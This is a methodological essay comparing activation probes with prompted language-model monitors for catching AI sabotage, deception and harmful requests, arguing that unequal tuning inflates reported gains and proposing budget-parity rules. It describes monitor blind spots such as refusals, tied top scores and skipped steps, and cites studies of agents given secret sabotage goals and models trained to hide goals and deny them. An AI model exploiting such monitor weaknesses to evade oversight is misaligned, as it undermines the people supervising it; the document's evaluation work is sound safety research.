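They also ran a control on six benchmarks, in which the same agent had the same time and hardware but could only run standard search algorithms over the settings in the model's configuration file. It could not change the model's architecture or its loss, the quantity that training minimises. The unrestricted gains in this table are averages over four runs.

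| Benchmark | Starting model tuned in its source paper? | Unrestricted gain | Gain from tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | No, fixed settings | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No, fixed settings | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
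| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone recovered about a tenth of the gain on the last three benchmarks but nearly half on DART-Eval and TIDMAD. The gains on ATAT are too small to compare. DART-Eval and TIDMAD are the only two of the six benchmarks whose source papers reported fixed settings. This pattern fits with tuning helping more when nobody has done it before, although with two benchmarks out of six it could be chance. The control covered only two of the ten models with fixed settings, so tuning might account for a larger share of the gains across all 20 benchmarks.

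The count of tuned models is weak evidence of how researchers treat rival methods, because the models counted were the best in their papers. Some, such as gRNAde and UniSite, were the authors' own proposals, and even those two had only fixed settings on record. As with the fault-prediction papers, a list of fixed settings doesn't prove that nobody searched for them.

The control holds effort constant, so if the agent gains 46% when it can change anything and 4% when it can only tune, a lack of effort on tuning can't explain the difference. On Mars-Bench, the extra gain came mainly from a stronger pretrained network. On PFDelta, the agent worked out a better training objective in two of its four runs and gained about 65%. In the other two it gained about 30%, still far more than from tuning alone.

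The part of the agents' gains that tuning can't recover may not come from new ideas. Zhong and colleagues conclude that nearly all the gains came from familiar engineering tricks, and replacing one well-known network with another is hardly a new idea. The unrestricted agent could also tune its new designs, so some of the remaining gain comes from tuning. A person with a wider choice of settings might have gained more from tuning alone than the search algorithms did.

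A monitoring team could run a similar control on its baseline. In the invented example at the start, the new probe scored 0.93 after 50 trials and the prompted monitor scored 0.90 with its first prompt. Suppose the team spent the same effort on the prompted monitor, changing only its prompt and settings, and reached 0.92. Unequal tuning would then account for two thirds of the reported 0.03 gain, and the switch to a probe for at most 0.01.

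### What a count of monitor papers would need

There seems to be no published count of tuning practice in papers on AI monitors, probes or language-model judges, though a small one in an appendix would be easy to miss. The fault-prediction survey offers a good template because it asks the same questions about both sides. For monitors, the questions would have to cover prompts as well as numerical settings:

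| To record for the new monitor and each baseline | If it is a probe | If it is a prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Configurations trained, including seeds | Combinations of prompt and model tried, including early drafts |
| Search range | Layers, pooling rules, regularisation strengths | Wordings, answer formats, models, reasoning effort |
| Labelled data | Examples used to train it and to choose settings | Examples in the prompt and examples used to choose it |
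| Final configuration | All settings | Full prompt and exact model version |
| Origin of the score | The team's own run, or an older paper | The team's own run, or an older paper |

Under *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for science that uses machine learning, researchers should describe how they trained and optimised their baselines. Many will not have done this, so a survey should count papers that report no tuning separately from papers that don't mention it. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) labels these cases "absent" and "unknown", but reports a single total of 12 papers for both. Writing to the researchers could resolve some of the unknowns.

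The count should also record what each paper claims, since an untuned prompt is a fair baseline for a claim about out-of-the-box use. To test whether papers that tune their baselines less report larger gains, one person could rate the tuning with the results hidden while another recorded the gains. Fifty randomly chosen papers would be enough for a first estimate. If about 22% of them discussed baseline tuning, as in fault prediction, the margin of error would be roughly 11 percentage points.

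## How recent papers tuned probes and prompted monitors

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 compare a new monitor with language models that judge text, and they differ widely in how much tuning each side got. Four of them are about probes. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI looked for sabotage by AI agents. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to spot conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for ways to detect requests for help with bioweapons using little compute.

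The fifth monitor, from *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), reads only text. It uses language models to check an answer for deception one fact at a time, and the paper compares it with five other prompted monitors.

| | Kramár and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the new monitor | About 2,500 automated designs, plus some by hand | 16 or 32 settings for each of 4 designs; 3 follow-up questions | A grid of settings for each of 6 designs | 3 designs; settings from earlier experiments | 2 ways of combining scores |
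| Seeds | Best of 100 | 1 | Average of 3 | Average of 3 data orders for fine-tuned models | None |
| Labelled training examples | 3,175 | 152,980 | Synthetic conversations, plus real ones in one experiment | About 70,000 | None |
| Prompts for the text monitors | 9 | The same prompts for every monitor | 4 for each model | 1 | 5 monitors, some from other tasks |
| Text monitors trained on the labels | No | No | Some | All but one | No |
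| Thresholds | Fitted for probes only | Set on the test data for both sides | Not needed for AUROC | Not needed for the main measure | Needed for the new monitor's score |
| Headline result | Best probes 2.4% to 2.6% error, best text monitor 2.04% | AUROC 0.987 against 0.977, and 0.980 against 0.976 | Probe level with models of 8 to 12 billion parameters | Probe level with a fine-tuned model 2% of the size | New monitor best on both benchmarks |

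### The search for a good probe

Kramár and colleagues kept the best of 100 seeds for every probe, old or new, so the seeds gave no probe an unfair advantage over another. Choosing the best seed also gained little. For the four best probes trained on short prompts, it cut test error by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with the median seed. (Test error here is a weighted average over nine sets of prompts, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.)

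Some of the new designs came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and its feedback included some long prompts of a kind otherwise found only in the test data. Even so, its final design had a test error of 2.53%, about the same as the researchers' own design, which had 2.50% or 2.64% depending on how it pooled the tokens. The automated search therefore can't explain why the new probes beat the old ones.

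The older linear probes were at a disadvantage, which Kramár and colleagues measured on a group of public text-classification tasks. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression, also a linear probe, had reached 0.944 on the same tasks in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Their best new probes scored 0.975, which would be a gain of 0.161 over their own linear probe, but about four fifths of that gain comes from under-tuning the baseline.

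For those public tasks, they switched their baseline to the logistic regression results. In the cyberattack comparison, they still used a linear probe from their own training set-up, and its test error was 6.18%. The gap between this probe and the new ones is probably exaggerated too.

The worst of the older probes had an error of 8.63%. It keeps a moving average of its score across tokens and outputs the highest average. Cunningham and colleagues chose its smoothing value, 0.5, because it did best in their preliminary experiments, and Kramár and colleagues kept that value for a different task.

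Kramár and colleagues seem to have changed other parts of the moving-average probe's method. Going by the published formulas, Cunningham and colleagues squeezed each token's score into the range from 0 to 1 before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues averaged raw scores, which lets a single extreme token dominate. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe needs strong regularisation because scores for single tokens vary so much, but Kramár and colleagues list one regularisation setting for all their probes. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, and a retuned version might do much better.

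Hollinsworth and colleagues searched more evenly. For each of four designs, they tried every combination of four learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and two weight-decay values. They also tried two optimisers for every design except the linear probe, so the linear probe had 16 configurations and the others had 32 each. All four designs did best at the highest learning rate tried. The linear probe's validation loss fell from 0.620 to 0.499, 0.442 and then 0.339 as the learning rate rose, so an even higher rate would probably have lowered it further.

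The narrow grid of learning rates mainly affects comparisons between probes. When the agent was Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the two most elaborate probes had an AUROC of 0.98 and the linear probe had 0.89. Part of that gap may come from the grid, although the final linear probe trained for up to six passes over the data instead of the single pass used in the search, which may have partly compensated. If higher learning rates do help, the probes' results against text monitors are slightly too low.

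### The search for a good prompt

Kramár et al. got their monitor prompt from colleagues. They then wrote eight more, some after studying examples that existing classifiers got wrong. On ordinary short prompts, none of the eight produced both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the original, and the team concluded that the original was reasonably well optimised.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Across the nine prompts, misses rose as false alarms fell, roughly along a straight line. The error measure is a weighted sum of the two, which on a straight line is lowest at one end unless the slope matches the weights. Another prompt may therefore have had a lower weighted error than the original, even though none had both fewer false alarms and fewer misses. The test also left out long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safety measures).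 Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve a prompt that disguised attacks, raising the attacks' success rate from 20% to 26%, but they don't report using it on the monitor's prompt.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote four prompt templates, tested them all on development data for each of six models, and kept the one with the highest average AUROC. They compared the probabilities the model gave to two possible replies, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, rather than asking for a written verdict. Comparing probabilities produces a graded score and avoids refusals.

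The choice of prompt template made a large difference for some models, especially the smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues chose the template using an earlier version of their datasets, so some models didn't get their best one. Their probes needed extra labelled data to beat their best prompted model, whereas some of Tillman and Mossing's probes beat prompting without it. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this difference partly to having optimised their prompts more.

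Cunningham and colleagues tried only one prompt, a question about biological harm added to the end of the conversation, and measured how likely the model was to answer that the conversation was harmful. This prompt matters little to their results because their other text monitors were fine-tuned models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues gave all their text monitors the same prompts. They describe the monitors' inputs, sampling settings and refusals in detail but don't mention trying other wordings. For the probes, however, they compared three wordings of the follow-up question they asked the agent. They did this on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of agent tasks in which some agents have secret instructions to do something harmful alongside their main task. Their test results came from the same two collections.

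On SHADE-Arena, replacing the question the researchers used with the one that usually scored highest changed the probes' AUROC for the largest Qwen agent by at most 0.02. On BashArena, the researchers used the highest-scoring question, which asks about a hidden side task. For the same agent, it raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 compared with the SHADE-Arena question. The best probe's reported AUROC on BashArena was 0.980, compared with 0.976 for the strongest text monitor. With the SHADE-Arena question, the probe would have scored about 0.95 at most, below the text monitor.

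Cai and colleagues took some of their baselines from earlier work on monitoring. One, CoT Red-Handed, scores an agent's reasoning and actions separately and takes a weighted average. Another, Constitutional Monitor, uses a prompt that its creators optimised on synthetic data. Its description matches the monitor by Storf and colleagues, who tuned their prompts to catch scheming by agents that use software tools. Cai and colleagues instead tested it on written answers, such as those of a financial adviser under pressure to misrepresent a risk. A prompt tuned for one task may not suit the other, so the baseline may not have been well tuned for this comparison despite its earlier optimisation.

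### Thresholds, refusals and skipped steps

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise the weighted error on validation data. Their prompted monitors return a verdict with no threshold to adjust. Even so, a prompted monitor had the lowest error in their main results, which count a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as much as a miss. An appendix repeats the comparison with an earlier weighting of 50 times.

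| Monitor | Test error, main weighting | Test error, earlier weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| New attention probe, highest-token pooling | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.96% |
| New attention probe, rolling-window pooling | 2.64% | 0.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 1.78% |

Kramár and colleagues write that the probe in the third row outperforms all the language models, but by their own figures it beats only Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, under the main weighting. Under the earlier weighting, it beats Flash but finishes just behind Pro. An older attention probe that they also trained on long prompts did slightly better than the new designs, at 2.38%, but worse than Flash and Pro.

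The ranking changes with the weighting partly because the researchers could adjust only the probes to suit it. For the earlier weighting, they gave the rolling-window probe a stricter threshold, which lowered its false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.7% to 0.2% but raised its misses on short attacks from 8.6% to 16.7%. Flash's verdicts stayed the same because it didn't return a graded score, so there was no threshold to adjust.

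The margins are also small compared with the effect of seed choice. Choosing seeds by test error would have been cheating, but it would have given the two best new probes errors of 1.7% and 1.9%, lower than that of Flash, the best text monitor.

Refusals complicate the comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score 21,720 steps taken by the largest Qwen agent. Claude refused 3,434 times, mostly because Anthropic's safety filter blocked material about cyberattacks. It refused about half of the steps that counted as sabotage and about 5% of the harmless ones. Treating the refusals as harmless would have put Claude's AUROC at or below 0.5, and dropping them would have removed most of the sabotage. The researchers therefore gave every refused step the highest suspicion score.

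That choice is reasonable for AUROC, but it makes recall at a 1% false-positive rate meaningless. If 5% of harmless steps share the highest possible score, no threshold can flag anything without also flagging at least that 5%. The monitor's recall at the 1% limit is then zero, however well it scored the steps it did accept. This table gives recall on SHADE-Arena at two false-positive limits, using the best of the four probes and the best of the commercial models that the researchers reached through their providers:

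| Agent | Best probe, 1% limit | Best commercial monitor, 1% limit | Best probe, 5% limit | Best commercial monitor, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 0% | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

At the 5% limit, a commercial monitor catches more than the best probe does for two of the three agents. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that their probes outperformed every text monitor. They do state in their main results that the probes had a higher AUROC on SHADE-Arena for only two of the three largest agents.

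Ties at the top of the scale cause the same problem without any refusals. On BashArena, when Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored its own actions, it gave the top score of 100 to 1.03% of 43,846 harmless steps, just over the 1% limit, so its recall counts as zero. If about 15 fewer of those steps had received the top score, it would have had a usable threshold. A prompt that reserves 100 for near-certain cases or averaging several scores for each step might fix this.

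To save money, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the commercial monitors and Kimi K3 score only every fourth step on BashArena, plus the last step of each run. Their charts show these results beside probe results for every step. They also made a fair comparison of most of the monitors with the best probe, using identical steps. On the Qwen agent's steps that Claude Haiku 5.5 scored, the probe's recall at the 1% limit was 73% and Haiku's was 35%.

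A monitor that skips steps still sees the evidence in them, because it reads the whole transcript up to each step it scores. But skipping would delay some alarms in real use by up to three steps, and a measure that treats each step separately doesn't capture that delay.

### Labelled data as part of the budget

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 152,980 labelled transcripts but did not train their text monitors on any. Whether this counts as unequal tuning depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

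One attraction of a prompted monitor is that it can work without labels, which a probe needs. Taking away the probe's training data would therefore leave no probe to compare. An operator with no labelled examples may also reasonably want to know whether a probe trained on someone else's data beats a prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested roughly that situation, since their training transcripts are mostly simple and artificial and their test transcripts come from agents at work. They have also released the data, so other teams can use it for free.

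An operator who has labels can use them to choose a language model's prompt, put examples in the prompt or fine-tune the model. If a study gives the labels only to the probe, the reported gain reflects the value of both the labels and the probe, so it does not by itself show that probes are better than language models at judging text.

McKenzie and colleagues reversed the ranking of their probes and the best prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, by changing only the probes' training data. Probes trained only on synthetic conversations did worse than Llama. When the training data also included labelled conversations from the development data, which resembled the test data, the probes did better than Llama. As few as 32 of these labelled examples gave a clear improvement.

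The researchers acknowledge that they didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples. The prompted models benefited from the development data only through the choice among four templates. That choice can extract at most two bits of information from more than 1,900 labelled conversations, far less than training can.

Probes look less impressive when their baselines are trained on the same labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes and nearly all their baselines on the same set of about 70,000 prompts. Their two better probes outperformed a fine-tuned model 2% of the size of the monitored model, but did worse than fine-tuned models 9% of its size or larger. In the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probes, had a higher average AUROC than they did.

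The probes beat a fine-tuned Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, but that model may have been poorly tuned. On one development dataset, its AUROC rose from below 0.7 to around 0.9 when the researchers changed how many batches of data they combined before each update. They suspect they still hadn't tuned the model enough.

A paper that claims one kind of monitor is better than another should therefore count labels as part of the tuning budget. Giving both monitors the same labels may not help them equally, because prompts seem to gain little from extra examples, as Tillman and Mossing found. If probes still perform better when the text monitor could use the same labels, their ability to learn from those labels with little compute is a real advantage.

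### Advantages for the text monitors

The text monitors also had advantages. They used far more computation per case, and Hollinsworth and colleagues let theirs reason in writing before giving a score. McKenzie and colleagues chose their prompts using development data that resembled the test data. They trained their main probes only on synthetic conversations, though they also used the development data to choose the probe design.

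These advantages don't make up for a lack of tuning. A large model with a poor prompt may lose to a probe that it would beat with a better prompt. If a probe wins, its operator has good reason to use it, but the result doesn't show how well the large model could do.

In several cases, the researchers also limited the larger models' reasoning. Kramár and colleagues set the thinking allowance for Gemini 2.5 Pro to its minimum of 128 tokens, although it often used more, and it performed worse than the cheaper Flash. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort. McKenzie and colleagues scored two fixed replies, so their prompted models could not reason. None of the three papers reports a search over reasoning effort.

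Probes and text monitors can also differ in the information they receive. For Kimi K3, the probes read activations computed with the model's earlier private reasoning in context, but the text monitors were not given that reasoning. This may have helped the probes. However, including the reasoning changed AUROC by less than 0.02 on Nemotron-3 Ultra and made the probes worse on the two smaller Nemotron models.

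In the study by Cai and colleagues, the new monitor is the one that does more work. One model splits the background information into single facts and gives each a weight w from 1 to 3 according to its importance. Another scores how far the answer omits, distorts, avoids or obscures each fact. The average of those four scores is m, and the final index is

(w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

With five facts, that makes 20 scores, while a simple judge gives one verdict. Averaging many scores reduces noise, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than from the theory of deception behind the four categories. Running the simple judge 20 times and averaging its answers would help show how much. One of the two benchmarks also has only 47 dialogues, so each dialogue changes accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and a small lead there would be weak evidence of a better method.

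### Differences too large for tuning to explain

Tuning could explain most of the accuracy differences, because they are small. Hollinsworth and colleagues highlight AUROC leads of 0.010 and 0.004, but their choice of follow-up question changed some scores by more than that. In the pilot by Storf and colleagues, a search over prompts raised partial AUROC by 0.19. Tuning could just as easily explain the half-point gap between Flash and the best Gemini probes.

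The difference is larger at the 1% false-positive limit. For the largest Qwen agent, the best probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. A gap that wide may well reflect a real advantage, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because recall at such a strict limit depends heavily on how a monitor assigns its highest scores, which the prompt can change.

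The older attention probe of Kramár and colleagues, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while their new rolling-window design missed 3%. Both had the same training data and 100 seeds, and the gap is too large to attribute to seeds or training settings. The older probe probably did worse because it takes a weighted average over all the tokens, up to about a million, which dilutes a short harmful passage. The new one takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Training the older probe on long prompts cut its misses to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute.

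Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. Their probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. No prompt could close the gap between these probes and a monitor that sees only the text, because a true denial and a false one can look the same.

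Even here, a simpler baseline that needs no training did just as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most elaborate probe. The advantage over text monitors therefore seems to come from access to the model's internal state or output probabilities rather than from the probe's design or training data.

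Probes and prompted monitors differ most in how much computation they need to run. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a million times less computation than language models with similar accuracy, assuming that the monitored model has already computed the activations. Tuning could change the size of the language model that a probe matches. In the work of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, replacing an average over tokens with the peak of a moving average took the probe from performing worse than a language model 0.6% of the monitored model's size to performing better than one 2% of its size. Better prompts could also let a smaller language model match a probe, but even a model a hundred times smaller would need thousands of times as much computation as the probe of McKenzie and colleagues.

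## Rules for giving both sides the same tuning budget

Budget parity is a rule that the new monitor and its baseline get the same tuning budget, measured in a stated unit such as trials, money, labelled examples, researcher hours or looks at the validation set. No single unit is enough, because two monitors can have equal budgets in any one unit and still be very unequally tuned.

### What to count

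Trials are the easiest unit to count, but their value depends on the search space. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tuned the optimiser AdamW on eight tasks using two search spaces, one entirely inside the other, with 20 trials per task in each. The narrower space gave better results on all eight tasks. On one image task, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the wide one. A baseline given as many trials as the new monitor could therefore still lose because its search ranges are too wide.

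Trials also differ in how much work they take. Retraining a probe with a new seed counts as one trial, and so does rewriting a prompt after reading 50 of its mistakes. A prompt copied from an earlier paper counts as one trial for the team that copies it, even if it was originally chosen from 45. The new method's starting settings may also come from months of development. Dahl and colleagues think such effort is nearly impossible to measure. Someone who tries 1,000 methods and publishes the one that works "without much tuning" has in effect done a lot of tuning.

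If the budget is counted in money, equal spending favours whichever monitor is cheaper to try. Suppose a validation set has 1,200 transcripts of about 10,000 tokens each. Testing one prompt means reading 12 million tokens, which costs $6 at 50 cents per million. Fitting a probe to stored activations might cost 2 cents. Thirty prompts would then cost $180, enough for 9,000 probes. In the normal model described earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.03 among configurations, 9,000 trials against 30 would give the probe an expected advantage of about 0.05 AUROC over an equally good prompted monitor. Real scores would level off sooner, which would shrink this advantage but not remove it.

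The same number of labelled examples can allow more tuning for one monitor than for another. If a team has only ten confirmed cases of sabotage, it needs most of them to train a probe, which leaves almost none for choosing the probe's settings. With a prompted monitor, the team can use all ten to choose between prompts.

Researcher hours come closest to what people mean by effort, but few teams record them. The tuning experiment by Anand and colleagues also showed that some people achieve much more than others in the same time.

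The last unit is a look at the validation set, which means any occasion when someone learns how a configuration performed on it. Equal looks don't produce equal selection optimism. In the same model, with validation noise of 0.02 and 30 looks each, the optimism is about 0.023 for a monitor whose configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, and about 0.040 if the standard deviation is 0.005, because the choice then depends mostly on noise. Looks also differ in how much information they provide. A search program may get one number, while a person who reads the misjudged transcripts may get ideas for the next ten prompts.

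Trials are probably the best main unit for the tuning budget, provided the team publishes its search spaces, caps money and hours, and lets both sides use the same labels.

### Equal counts in two probe papers

It is hard to judge from the number of trials whether two methods were tuned fairly. For example, in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using as few as one positive example. They tried 30 combinations of settings for an attention probe but only eight for a linear probe.

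The attention probe's advantage of 30 combinations to eight is smaller than it looks, because it had two settings to tune, with six learning rates and five weight-decay values. The linear probe had only its regularisation strength, and its eight values covered a ten-million-fold range. It also came in four versions with different pooling rules, so it had 32 combinations if pooling counts as a setting.

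The sweeps appear only in an appendix. For their main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed every setting because they had too few positive examples to hold any out for validation. The appendix also has results with tuned regularisation, but the stated number of positives leaves out the examples used for tuning, so a probe listed as trained on five positives may have needed more.

Their main finding is that training on many extra negatives helps when positives are scarce. Both sides of that comparison use the same probes, so unequal searches between probe types hardly matter. But using the same regularisation setting on both sides may not be fair, because in the software they used, this setting multiplies a total training loss that grows with the number of examples. Relative to the data, regularisation is about 175 times weaker with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives than with 5 of each. The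 tuned results in the appendix are therefore a better test of the finding.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five probes on deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and kept nearly every setting fixed. For logistic regression, they copied the regularisation strength from earlier deception probes on a much larger model. For the attention probe, they used one learning rate and one training length throughout.

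Two of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes are mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average activations of the two classes and have no settings to tune. Giving every probe no tuning trials does not hurt these two but may lower the scores of the other three. Bajwa and Poesio searched only over layers and picked the one where a mass-mean probe did best, which they acknowledge slightly favours mass-mean probes. On held-out sycophancy data, the last-token mass-mean probe scored 0.879 and last-token logistic regression scored 0.847, a gap that better regularisation or another layer might close.

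All five probes may also be poorly tuned. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe had an AUROC of 0.755 on one set of real conversations, while McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 with a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the most plausible reason is their smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. But they also cite a test in which McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on the 70-billion-parameter one. That difference is only 0.03, so unless results on the real conversations are unusually sensitive to model size, most of the 0.2 gap has another cause. Possible causes include untuned settings, a smaller training sample and lower numerical precision.

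### Rules that go beyond counting

A team can tune each monitor until more tuning stops helping, instead of fixing the number of trials. Wen and colleagues did this in their comparison of optimisers. They started near the settings in each optimiser's original paper, changed one setting at a time, and kept a change only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, repeating this until no single change met that threshold. In one example, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.282 with a longer warm-up and then to 3.263 with smaller batches, before levelling off. They also note that the creators of the optimiser Soap were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and that the speed-up claimed for Soap was the closest to the re-test result.

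The threshold for stopping has to be larger than the noise in the validation score, or chance improvements will keep the search going. The curve may also flatten only because the team has run out of ideas. For example, if every prompt asks for a yes or no, the curve will flatten, perhaps far below what prompts asking for a score from 1 to 10 could reach. Changing one setting at a time can also miss improvements that need two changes at once.

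A second check is whether the best value lies at the edge of the range searched. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, recommends widening the range and searching again when it does. Under this rule, Hollinsworth and colleagues would have had to try higher learning rates for their probes. The rule can't apply where the range has a natural limit, such as a model's last layer. The guide also warns against ranges in which a large share of trials fail outright, since those trials waste the budget.

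Papers should report performance at several tuning budgets, because the ranking can change with the budget. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on nine tasks. DiLoCo had the best expected score with up to five trials, because only 1% of its configurations failed, compared with 70% or more for the others. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon overtook it. At 100 trials, NAdamW did best if one configuration had to serve all nine tasks, and Muon did best if each task could have its own.

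The baseline should also get the new method's data and pooling wherever it can use them. When Kantamneni and colleagues let both kinds of probe read the whole text, more than half of the new probes' wins disappeared. A text monitor can use the probe's labelled examples, even though it can't pool activations.

Both sides must tune for the same goal too. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with the same settings but two planned training lengths, 186,666 and 233,333 steps. The median errors were nearly identical at 22.7% and 22.6%. Someone comparing training speeds would call the shorter run faster, but the longer one was slower only because nobody had tried to make it faster.

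Finally, the people who know the baseline best can tune it or choose its search space. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) did this for many of the 16 models in *TabArena*, a benchmark for predictions from tables of data. Where possible, they started from the search space in a model's original paper and settled the details with its authors. They then ran each tunable model with its default configuration and 200 random ones, allowing up to an hour for each configuration on each split of the data. They published the default and tuned results side by side.

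However, model developers supplied search spaces mainly for newer methods. For the five standard tree-based methods, the benchmark team adapted search spaces from earlier work. The older methods, which are the usual baselines, therefore had nobody with a particular stake in their results choosing their search spaces, although the team had long experience with them.

An AI agent could tune both sides with more equal skill. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) had agents write new search spaces for five kinds of model, then tested them under TabArena's usual limit of 200 random configurations. A monitoring team could have one agent tune both the team's probe and its prompts, with the same instructions and number of hours for each. The agent might still be better at tuning one than the other, but it would have no stake in the new monitor winning.

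### How AlgoPerf does it

AlgoPerf is a competition for optimisers, with written rules about tuning. Entrants submit a training algorithm, and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach a target on each of several tasks, using the same hardware. Entrants can't alter the models, and only the batch size may be set separately for each task. There are two contests, which the organisers score separately:

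| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Entrant supplies one search space for all tasks | No search outside the timed run |
| Trials per task | 20 in the 2023 rules, 5 in the first competition | 1 |
| What counts | Time taken by the fastest trial | Total time, including any tuning |
| Time limit | Standard | 3 times the standard, cut to 1.5 times in 2026 |

Under the 2023 rules, the organisers repeat each measurement five times and use the median, so a lucky search doesn't decide the result. They also guard against entrants who find ideal settings for the known tasks in advance. After entries close, they draw altered versions of the tasks, for example with a different activation function in the network. An entry that fails an altered task loses its credit for the original.

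The first competition had 18 entries from 10 teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report that the organisers tuned separate baselines for the external tuning and self-tuning contests. Five entries beat the baseline in external tuning, but only one did in self-tuning. The self-tuning winner would have come eighth in the external contest. Similarly, an untuned monitor could look mediocre among tuned ones and still be the best choice for someone who can't tune.

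The 2026 round had 13 self-tuning entries, and an updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW won. The second-placed entry nominally used AdEMAMix, a newer optimiser that adds a slow-moving average to AdamW. But the entry phased the average in over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so the average had little effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2026) conclude that the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An AdEMAMix entry that did use the average came twelfth. Without a check of the phase-in schedule, AdEMAMix would have received credit for the performance of a well-tuned baseline.

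Two other entries used Muon and scored 0.285 and 0.423. When the organisers swapped parts between them, better settings accounted for about four fifths of the difference in score and faster software for the rest. Both entries followed the same rules, so shared rules alone don't ensure equally good tuning.

### A worked example

The following protocol, with invented prices and results, compares a probe with a prompted monitor for catching sabotage by a coding agent. The team has 5,600 labelled transcripts and divides them so that no task appears in more than one set:

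| Set | Sabotage | Harmless | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 1,600 | Fit probes; supply examples for prompts |
| Validation | 200 | 1,000 | Score every trial |
| Test | 400 | 2,000 | Score the final monitors once |

The team tunes both sides for AUROC and writes down the rules and search spaces before the first trial. Each side gets 30 trials, at most $500, and at most 25 hours of one person's time. The first 15 trials are random draws from the search space, so the team can estimate how performance changes with budget. For the other 15, the person tuning may use what they have learned, including from reading the monitor's mistakes.

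The probe search covers six layers, four pooling rules and a range of regularisation strengths. The team trains each configuration from three seeds and counts this as one trial because it averages their scores, whereas keeping the best of the three would count as three trials. The prompt search covers five designs, three answer scales, zero to 16 worked examples and two language models. A trial costs $6 with the small model and $24 with the large one, so the team runs at most five trials with the large one.

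After 30 trials, the team checks two things for each side:

- whether the last ten trials raised the best validation score by more than 0.01
- whether the best value of any numerical setting lies at the edge of its range

If either is true for one side, both sides get ten more trials, up to a maximum of 60. A side whose curve has flattened will probably gain little from the extra trials, but including them keeps the counts equal. The threshold can't be much smaller than 0.01 because, with 200 sabotage cases, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.015, although much of that error is shared when all configurations are tested on the same transcripts.

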